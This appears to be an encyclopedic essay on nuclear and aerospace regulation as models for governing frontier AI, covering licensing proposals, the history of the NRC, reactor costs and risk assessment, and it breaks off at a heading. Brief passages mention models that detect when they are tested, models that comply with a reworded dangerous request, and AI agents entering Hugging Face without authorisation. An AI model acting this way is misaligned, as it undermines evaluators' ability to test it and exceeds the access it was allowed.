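# Nuclear and Aerospace Regulation as Models for Governing Advanced AI

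## What it means to regulate AI like a reactor or a rocket

Nuclear reactors, airliners and space rockets can kill people who never agreed to the risk, and in most countries operating one requires approval from a public authority. Over the past century, governments have developed ways to regulate these machines, including operating licences, design approvals, on-site inspectors, accident investigators, compulsory insurance, and controls on the sale of fuel and parts. Many proposals for governing advanced AI draw on these measures. Scholars had compared AI with nuclear technology for some years before the leaders of one AI company brought the comparison into politics in May 2023.

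### The proposals of 2023 and 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. His main proposal, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), was a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. He also wanted developers to test models before release. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he told senators the US should move first but that "to be effective we do need something global". His example of a global body was the UN's nuclear agency. TribLive's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* reports that Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who testified beside him, also wanted a regulator but compared it to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves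 medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked instead for rules on particular uses of AI.

Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the international half of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as future AI systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. They expected that projects to build it would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The new authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. These powers would go well beyond those of the IAEA, which leaves national regulators to decide whether a reactor may run. Companies would begin by adopting parts of the scheme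 voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The authority would deal only with existential risk, leaving each country to decide what an AI may say, and developers working below a capability threshold would need no licence and face no audit.

The effect of such rules depends on which models they cover. The usual target is the frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer can estimate this number before training starts,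 when nobody yet knows for certain what the model will be able to do. However, the amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

Both of the 2023 ideas came back in the autumn of 2026. In October Altman described three possible futures to his staff, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, which relayed a report in The Information based on people familiar with the conversation. In the first, an international body modelled on the IAEA inspects advanced AI. In the second, the leading laboratories merge their work in an organisation like CERN, the European particle physics centre. In the third, which he called terrible, a single company gets a self-improving AI and shuts everyone else out. He seemed to favour the international body, though this is a second-hand account of a private talk.

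On 30 November, he and Brockman publicly proposed something weaker. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that they asked for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. But they did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In 2023 they had wanted an authority with the power to inspect and restrict.

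Their choice of measure also shows how unsettled thresholds for AI are. They favoured perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures with one another and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Reactor regulators do not face these problems when they measure power in megawatts.

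Others came closer to licensing. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called on the same day for government authority to block models that fail safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill, already introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. Another proposal borrows from finance. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokers police themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

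### What the proposals borrow

"Regulate AI like nuclear power" can mean at least seven different things, and a legislature can adopt any one of them without the rest.

The most demanding requirement is to get permission before acting. A licence is a public authority's permission to do something otherwise illegal, so the activity stays forbidden until the authority grants one. Certification is narrower. It is an authority's finding that a design or product meets a set standard. In aviation, the aircraft design needs a certificate and the airline needs a licence. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have licensed a developer's whole effort, whereas a certificate would cover a finished model.

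Proof of safety is a separate idea from permission, though the two usually go together. It concerns whether the developer must show that its system is safe enough or the state must show that it is dangerous. OpenAI's November proposal puts the burden of proof on developers but names no authority that could refuse them permission. Inspection means that outsiders examine what a firm does, whether or not it needed permission to begin.

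Two more elements operate mainly after an accident. Investigators establish the causes and publish them so that other operators can change their practices. Liability rules determine who pays for the harm. They can also make a firm more careful beforehand, through the price of its insurance, without requiring an official to judge whether its product is safe.

The last two, input controls and export controls, concern supply. With input controls, states restrict access to what a dangerous activity needs, such as enriched uranium for a bomb or, in the AI proposals, the most advanced chips. Export controls require permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or share them with foreign nationals.

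Actual bills mix these elements. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing safety, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's account of the Act describes no licence requirement, since a developer may go ahead until the Secretary orders it to stop. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by several large technology companies in September 2026, includes only the checks. The companies promise internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the audit reports, but the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out.

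### What scholars have done with the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, gives the fullest reply to the common objection that AI is nothing like uranium. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined nuclear terms with artificial intelligence. She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, made no recommendation for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular AI applications such as weapons.

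Hatz sorts the 43 studies into four problem areas. The first group covers the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. Toby Ord, for instance, looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that rivals in AI would also stay close behind a secretive leader, who would then have little time for safety work left until the end. The second group deals with security between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rework the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction into a threat to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. The third group covers international institutions and often uses the IAEA as a model, though most of these studies also stress that the agency has trouble with enforcement and that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.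 The fourth group, on domestic safety regulation, is relatively new and looks to bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks.

Her central finding is that the nuclear case is more useful for its concepts, its warnings and its precedents for bold proposals than as a set of institutions to copy. Concepts such as deterrence and stability help analysts say exactly how a contest over AI would differ from the Cold War. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw an attempt to lock in US dominance, and an AI treaty that froze one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. And if the physicist Niels Bohr could propose international control of atomic energy to Churchill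 and Roosevelt, serious people can at least debate an international monopoly over AI chips.

This is right, but it offers little help to someone drafting a statute. Hatz grants that her three functions need only some common ground between the fields, while direct transfer of a policy needs close similarity. A licensing agency for AI is a direct transfer. Her selection criteria would also probably have excluded a scholar who studied nuclear governance and found nothing to recommend for AI. The 43 works show how people use the comparison, but not whether a reactor-style licence would make AI safer. That depends on how the licence works and which differences between the technologies affect it.

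### Where AI differs

A trained model is a file that can be copied for the price of storage by anyone who obtains it, whereas a state that wants more enriched uranium must enrich more. This difference is greatest for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A regulator who withdraws permission for such a model cannot recall the copies. Hatz cites Girish Sastry and colleagues, leading advocates of control over computing hardware, who admit that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. Still, chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Mauricio Baker, another scholar in the review, argues that focusing inspections on hardware could reduce the problem of verification to a size that nuclear arms control has handled before.

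AI is also general-purpose. An airliner carries people through the air, and an aviation authority can specify how to do that safely. The same language model can draft a letter, repair a program or answer a question about a virus, and its users keep finding uses that its developer never listed. A certificate would have to cover those uses too. That is a reason to regulate particular uses, as IBM wanted in 2023, though a rule about hospital software does little about a stolen model.

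One objection to the nuclear comparison is that private firms build most advanced AI, while states controlled nuclear technology from the start. This has some force against plans that imitate the Manhattan Project, in which the government employed the people who understood the bomb. It has much less force against reactor licensing or aircraft certification, since private companies in the US run reactors and build airliners but still need approval. Private development does raise a concern about expertise and influence, because AI firms know more about the technology than any official who would judge them. Critics add that strict rules would entrench the few companies able to meet them.

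AI products also change faster than reactors. A reactor runs for decades on one basic design, while frontier developers replace their models within months, so a review that took several years would end after the model was no longer sold. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" when objecting to a proposed three-year federal bar on state AI rules. His point applies equally to slow licensing.

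Finally, AI researchers have no agreed account of how accidents happen. Nuclear engineers can trace how a reactor core might lose its cooling and estimate the probability that each pump or valve involved would fail. AI researchers disagree about which catastrophes are plausible, and even more about the steps that lead to them, and they cannot simply read a model's parameters to learn why it acted as it did. They are starting to gain experience from real incidents. In July 2026 a large number of AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, got into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without authorisation, an incident that Baker Botts links to the tougher line some federal agencies have since taken. But regulators cannot derive failure rates from a few incidents involving models that developers soon replace. Of the five differences, this one is probably the greatest obstacle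 to any scheme that depends on calculating risk. It is much less of an obstacle to accident investigation, because the purpose of an investigation is to find out what went wrong.

### AI law in December 2026

Current AI laws borrow little from reactor regulation. None of those discussed here requires a developer to obtain a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act draws on the risk management of product safety law, as Hatz notes, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The US still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, a survey of the new requirements by the lawyer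 Tam. New York's RAISE Act, with broadly similar duties, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its broad 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC says the change removes important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could still change the US rules, but the current plan for the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in force.

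## Licensing nuclear reactors

An American utility needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both to build a reactor and to run it. Five commissioners lead the NRC, which Congress created by breaking up an older agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

The older agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), founded in 1946, which also made the country's nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress allowed commercial nuclear power and told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry. During the 1960s more and more critics said that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed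 that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law separating them that October, and the NRC took over regulation on 19 January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the rest of the AEC later became part of the Department of Energy.

Supporters of the nuclear industry also wanted safety licensing separated from promotion. When one agency both judges whether reactors are safe and works to get them built, outsiders cannot tell whether an approval reflects the evidence, so even a sound approval does not reassure them.

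Some current plans for AI would recreate a mild version of the AEC's conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend models, but the Commerce Department also promotes American business. In 2025 the department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from the same year, would assign the testing of advanced models to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional work and develops AI in its own laboratories.

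A drawback of separation is that officials whose only job is safety have less reason to approve anything doubtful, because they take the blame for an accident but get little credit for a plant that runs well. Critics of the NRC say this happened after 1975.

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) makes a different criticism, that it was a mistake to put a whole technology under one agency. No government in 1900 set up a Department of Electricity to write rules for houses, telephones and toasters, and the essay argues that AI should likewise fall under each industry's existing rules. This is a good argument against an agency that would supervise every use of AI, but a weaker one against licensing a few frontier models.

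### From application to operation

Part 50, named after its place in the federal regulations, is the older of the NRC's two main licensing routes and has two steps. Every reactor that was running in the US before 2023 was licensed this way. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes both steps.

A company that wants to build a reactor first submits a safety analysis report, which describes the proposed reactor and site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and explains which features would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review. They then examine the design, the local population, the risk of earthquakes and floods, the emergency plans, and whether the company is technically competent to run a reactor. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the application and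 reports to the commissioners. The staff also prepare an environmental impact statement. Finally, a board of one lawyer and two technical specialists holds a public hearing, which opponents can ask to join as full parties. If the application passes these reviews, the NRC issues a construction permit.

To run the plant, the company needs an operating licence as well as the permit. The NRC explains that the applicant finishes the design during construction and then applies for this licence. The application describes the plant as built and sets its operating limits. The staff and the advisory committee do another review, and there is a second hearing if someone affected by the plant requests one. So a company can spend billions on a reactor before knowing whether it will be allowed to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never ran commercially, largely because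 local authorities refused to take part in evacuation planning.

In 1989 the NRC introduced a second route, Part 52, to reduce that risk. It offers a combined licence, which permits construction and also permits operation if the finished plant meets agreed criteria for a list of inspections, tests and analyses. The NRC checks the results when the plant is ready, and opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the company has missed or will miss one of the criteria.

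Part 52 also lets the NRC settle some questions before anyone applies to build. An early site permit approves a location for ten to twenty years, before a reactor has to be chosen. A design certification approves a standard reactor design for fifteen years and is not tied to a particular site. The NRC can then change the design only if it finds that the design broke the rules in force when it was certified, or that the change is needed to protect the public adequately. In return, the designer must submit an essentially complete plant design at the start.

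Applicants pay for the review by the hour. The standard rate for fiscal year 2026 is $337, and developers of advanced reactors pay $154 for certain work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Licensees also pay an annual fee of about $5.6 million for each operating reactor, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. By law, these fees must cover nearly all of the NRC's budget apart from certain excluded activities.

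A longer licensing review costs the applicant more, but it mostly shifts the bill between companies without enlarging the NRC's budget. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) projects $188 million in fees for particular services, including licensing reviews, and $631 million in annual fees. The annual fees make up whatever the service fees do not cover, within a total that Congress sets. President Trump's argument that hourly billing rewards the agency for being slow is therefore doubtful.

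Oversight continues once a plant is running. In June 1974 the AEC began a pilot programme that placed inspectors at reactor sites, according to Lochbaum's *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (2014), and the NRC made the practice permanent in 1977. Each plant now has at least two of these resident inspectors, who visit the control room, watch the operators work and read their logs. Federal rules reproduced by FindLaw require the plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of regular employees. They may stay at one site for at most seven years (Occupational Health & Safety, *Resident Inspectors Chosen for New Vogtle Units*, 2019), which limits how close they can grow to the people they inspect.

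The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. But officials do not always use this power. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, then agreed to let it run some weeks longer. During the inspection, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay partly to spare the owner expense. By then, the agency had had no duty to promote nuclear power for about 25 years.

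### The safety record and the dispute over cost

Nuclear power has caused very few deaths for the amount of electricity it produces. In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with 2.8 for gas and 24.6 for coal, mostly from air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity that 100,000 Americans use in a year, counting industry. The death rates are worldwide averages, so they don't show how much American licensing contributed to nuclear power's safety. Critics of licensing can also use them to make their best argument, that the rules caused deaths if they kept utilities burning coal when they would otherwise have built reactors.

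Whether they did so depends on why American reactors became so expensive. Between 1954 and 1978 the US authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Of those the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. Trump's executive order of May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), attributes this to the agency guarding against remote risks while ignoring the cost of doing so. The physicist Bernard Cohen had similarly argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that steadily tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after allowing for inflation, and that much of the expense came from regulators changing requirements during construction.

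Slowing demand and high interest rates could also explain the timing. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors that had entered review, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*. They had already begun building nearly half of them, with the regulator's permission. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates made ten-year construction projects much more expensive. Rule changes may have been the final reason for cancelling some of these plants, but weak demand would have stopped many of them anyway.

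The two reactors completed under the new system are units 3 and 4 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. Their owners expected to pay about $14 billion and to have both running by 2017. The units entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion. The delay came after the NRC had issued the licences in February 2012, following a review of about four years. Most of what went wrong was bad management of a very large building project. Builders started before the detailed engineering was complete, prefabricated sections arrived late or defective, and the designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation also contributed, because Westinghouse had to redesign the building that shields the reactor after the NRC adopted a rule on aircraft impacts in 2009, and later changes to the approved design needed the agency's permission.

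NuScale, which designs small reactors, is a better example of the cost of the review itself. It applied for certification at the end of 2016. NRC staff completed their technical review in 2020, and the certification became final in early 2023. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour, though some of that was engineering that any reactor would need rather than a cost of regulation. By the time the NRC certified the design, NuScale was already seeking approval for a more powerful version. Its first planned customers abandoned their project later that year as the expected price of its electricity rose.

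Researchers have tried to separate the causes with larger datasets. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, but costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the data were misleading. They objected that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest paid during construction and so hide much of the cost of delay, and that it included early experimental and demonstration reactors, which distort the trend.

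In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American plants by component. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and workers on recent projects got far less done per hour than the industry had assumed. This is the most useful of the three papers for judging regulation, though its categories do not show how much of the cost regulation caused. A supervisor who checks welds may be there because the NRC requires it, because the contractor is disorganised, or both.

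The evidence shows that changing rules during construction raises costs, and that a design can be out of date before a review lasting several years is finished. It does not support the claim that licensing alone made nuclear power unaffordable, since South Korea also licenses its reactors and has kept them affordable.

### The overhaul of the NRC

Congress and the president have tried to make the agency faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to regulate in a way that does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The agency rewrote its mission statement accordingly in January 2025. Trump's order went further, giving the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it, by 23 November 2026. The new rules would require the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on continued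 operation of an existing one within a year, with caps on fees to enforce the deadlines. The order also called for staff cuts, a smaller advisory committee and a review of the assumption that any dose of radiation does some harm.

The NRC missed the deadline for much of this. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), in its 1 September schedule, lists more than a dozen final rules with dates in 2027, including the main reactor licensing rule and the radiation rule. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the work would run "well into next year". The NRC did cap its fees from August 2026, but left the 18-month limit to a later rule.

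Besides the caps, the NRC had made other changes by early December. In March it completed Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors, under a 2019 law. The older rules, as the NRC acknowledges, assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 relies less on detailed design rules and more on the applicant's calculation of accident risks. In October the NRC agreed to let applicants reuse test results from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and Defense. A rule on contested hearings took effect for new cases on 3 December. Under it, the NRC expects complex hearings to end within about 11 to 13.5 months, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Another rule, due in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections, would largely confine the advisory committee to legally required reviews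 and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

The agency is trying to move faster with fewer experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The losses also raised the standard hourly rate, because the agency now spreads its overheads across fewer reviewers.

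The overhaul has reopened the argument of 1974. The order says that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", which is close to what Congress asked of the AEC. The NRC does not build reactors or fund them, so the conflict is smaller than the AEC's was. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that Trump's orders had compromised the agency's independence, in part because it must now get White House approval for changes to its rules. Nieh rejected this and told Murphy that the commission still makes its own decisions. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

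### AI licensing bills and Sunstein's commission

In September 2023, soon after Altman's testimony, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, who would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

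Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed a narrower plan in April 2024, with the same compute threshold as the FRONTIER Act. The licensing authority would consider only whether a model had enough safeguards against helping people make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Developers would notify the authority before training and obtain a licence before release, and the tier of licence would determine how widely they could share the model. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill drops the word "licence" but would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part in the Department of Energy's testing programme. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

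Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, made the most explicit recent appeal to the NRC as a model in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026). He proposed a new agency, with perhaps five members, that would investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review most of its actions. It might have to report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation. Licensing is the NRC's most distinctive feature, but Sunstein writes only that the commission "might have licensing authority" and that this is not clear. He is equally unsure whether AI companies should fund the commission.

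He would like the commission to be independent, meaning that the president could remove its members only for good cause. But he thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress can still arrange this, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected independent agencies in general, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. A president could instead promise publicly not to dismiss members without good cause, though no court could enforce the promise.

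Congress can still separate AI safety regulation from the promotion of AI, as it did for nuclear power in 1974, without the Court's approval. This requires only a separate agency, which can answer to the president, as the Environmental Protection Agency always has. But Congress may no longer be able to protect such an agency from a president who wants faster approvals. This is a serious weakness for AI regulation, because strict licensing will be hardest to defend when a government believes it is in a race.

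### Which steps need a stable design

Reactor licensing can separate construction from operation because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. An error during construction costs money, and the NRC can safely let a company start building before the design is finished. AI development has no such harmless stage, because a model acquires its abilities during training, and its developer may give it tools and use it internally long before releasing it to the public. A licence required only for release, as in Romney's plan, would not prevent the model from being stolen or causing harm before then.

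The closest counterpart to a Part 50 construction permit would be permission to begin a large training run. The developer could describe the computing power it intends to use, its security, the tests it will run during training and the results that would make it stop. It could not describe the finished model in the way a reactor designer can describe a reactor, so an official could judge only the precautions.

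Part 52's acceptance criteria would be useful at the next stage. The regulator and the developer would agree on the tests and the required results before training, so neither could change the standard after seeing the results. But the tests would prove less about a model than they do about a reactor. Measuring the flow through a pump shows how that pump will perform, whereas a model that refuses a hundred dangerous requests may comply with the next one if the user words it differently. Some models can also detect that they are being tested.

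A fifteen-year certificate has no plausible AI counterpart, since even NuScale had moved on to a new version of its reactor before it received one. If every revision of a model needed a fresh approval, companies would delay all updates, including security fixes. Part 53 offers a better approach, requiring licensees to keep their risk analysis up to date and control changes so that the approved safety margins remain, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. An AI regulator could likewise allow routine updates and require a new review only when tests showed a substantial gain in a dangerous ability, though it would miss any gain the tests failed to detect.

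Hearings on individual models would also take too long, since even the NRC's streamlined hearings last about a year. The public could instead comment on the standard tests and thresholds, which would apply to many models.

Other parts of the system depend much less on what the company is building. An early site permit approves a location before anyone chooses a reactor design, and a regulator could similarly approve the physical and computer security of a data centre before anyone chooses a model. Resident inspectors could watch training, testing and internal use as they happened, whichever model was involved. They would need the same access as employees and enough expertise to recognise a problem. People with that expertise are difficult to recruit when AI companies can pay specialists far more than a government does. Annual fees from the companies could pay for the inspectors, though an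 agency funded by a handful of companies would depend heavily on each.

Licensing the developer and its facilities would therefore make more sense than licensing each model. The regulator could suspend the licence if the developer's security, testing or handling of incidents fell below the standard. This would give up the assurance that a reactor licence is meant to provide, namely that officials have examined a particular machine and found it safe. The regulator would also have to find developers who never applied. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) points out that a nuclear plant is a massive construction, while dangerous work with AI can go on in an ordinary-looking office. Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, which is much harder to hide than an office, but running a stolen or published model does not.

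## Numerical risk limits and safety cases

Part 53, the NRC's new licensing route for advanced reactors, relies heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. British regulators ask the operator for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a British reactor normally includes a probabilistic risk assessment. AI researchers and companies have borrowed from both methods.

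### From design rules to probabilities

American reactor designers of the 1960s followed fixed rules about which accidents a plant had to survive. For example, they assumed that the largest cooling pipe broke in two and one safety component failed at the same moment, then showed that the remaining equipment would still cool the fuel. Regulators excluded worse combinations of failures as too unlikely to matter, though nobody had calculated their probability.

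In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a study that would calculate the risk of reactor accidents. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team examined two plants in detail. They began with events that could upset a reactor, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and used branching diagrams called event trees to trace what would follow as each safety system worked or failed. Where they had no record of how often a whole system failed, they worked it out from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and switches, and from estimates of how often operators make mistakes.

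A small event tree shows the arithmetic. Suppose that some initiating event happens at a plant once in 100 years on average. The first barrier against an accident fails in 1 of every 100 such events, and the second fails in 1 of every 10 cases where the first has already failed. The frequency of an accident is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Over 100,000 years of operation, the events would divide up like this:

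| Path through the tree | Expected number in 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Initiating event occurs | 1,000 |
| First barrier holds | 990 |
| First barrier fails, second holds | 9 |
| Both barriers fail | 1 |

Multiplying the two barriers' separately measured failure rates is valid only if the barriers fail independently, and real barriers often share a weakness. Suppose that in 1 of every 200 initiating events a single cause, such as a fire, defeats both barriers. That alone produces 5 accidents among the 1,000 events, so the accident frequency is at least 1/100 × 1/200, or 1 in 20,000 a year, at least five times the first estimate. Making the second barrier ten times more reliable would cut the first estimate to one in a million, but it would not prevent any of the five accidents with a shared cause. Moving the barriers apart would reduce the risk more.

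Something similar happened in March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work. A worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material sealing a hole for electrical cables. The fire spread along the cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Operators kept the fuel covered with water by using pumps meant for other purposes.

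Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Their summary for the public compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites and gave little sense of how uncertain the figures were. After strong criticism, the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel approved of the method but found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because it had little data and no good way to account for failures with a shared cause. The panel could not tell whether the true risk was higher or lower than the estimate. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

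Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Water had leaked through a stuck valve, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error added more to the risk than the huge pipe break that the design rules focused on. The team's ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of the total risk, which was probably too optimistic. Worldwide, three major accidents have destroyed or badly damaged five power reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one core per 4,000 reactor-years. This comparison is rough because it includes the very different Soviet reactor at Chernobyl.

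### The NRC's safety goals

The NRC first set numerical safety goals for reactors in August 1986. Under its policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and the same limit applies to the risk of dying from cancer. About 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first goal limits the added risk of accidental death to about 1 in 2 million a year.

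Nobody can observe a risk that small, and calculating it requires estimating the wind, the evacuation and the effects of radiation as well as the accident. The NRC therefore uses two simpler measures. Core damage frequency, or how often the fuel would overheat enough to be damaged, should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The 1986 policy also suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff struggled to define "large". For existing plants, they settled on a limit of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year for large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate, and kept the one-in-a-million figure for new designs.

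These figures are goals. A plant that exceeds one does not automatically lose its licence, and a plant with a low calculated risk must still follow the design rules. The NRC uses the calculations mainly to decide which equipment deserves the most attention and whether a new requirement would reduce risk enough to justify its cost. Regulators of aircraft and rocket launches also use numerical limits, some of which are binding.

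### The British safety case

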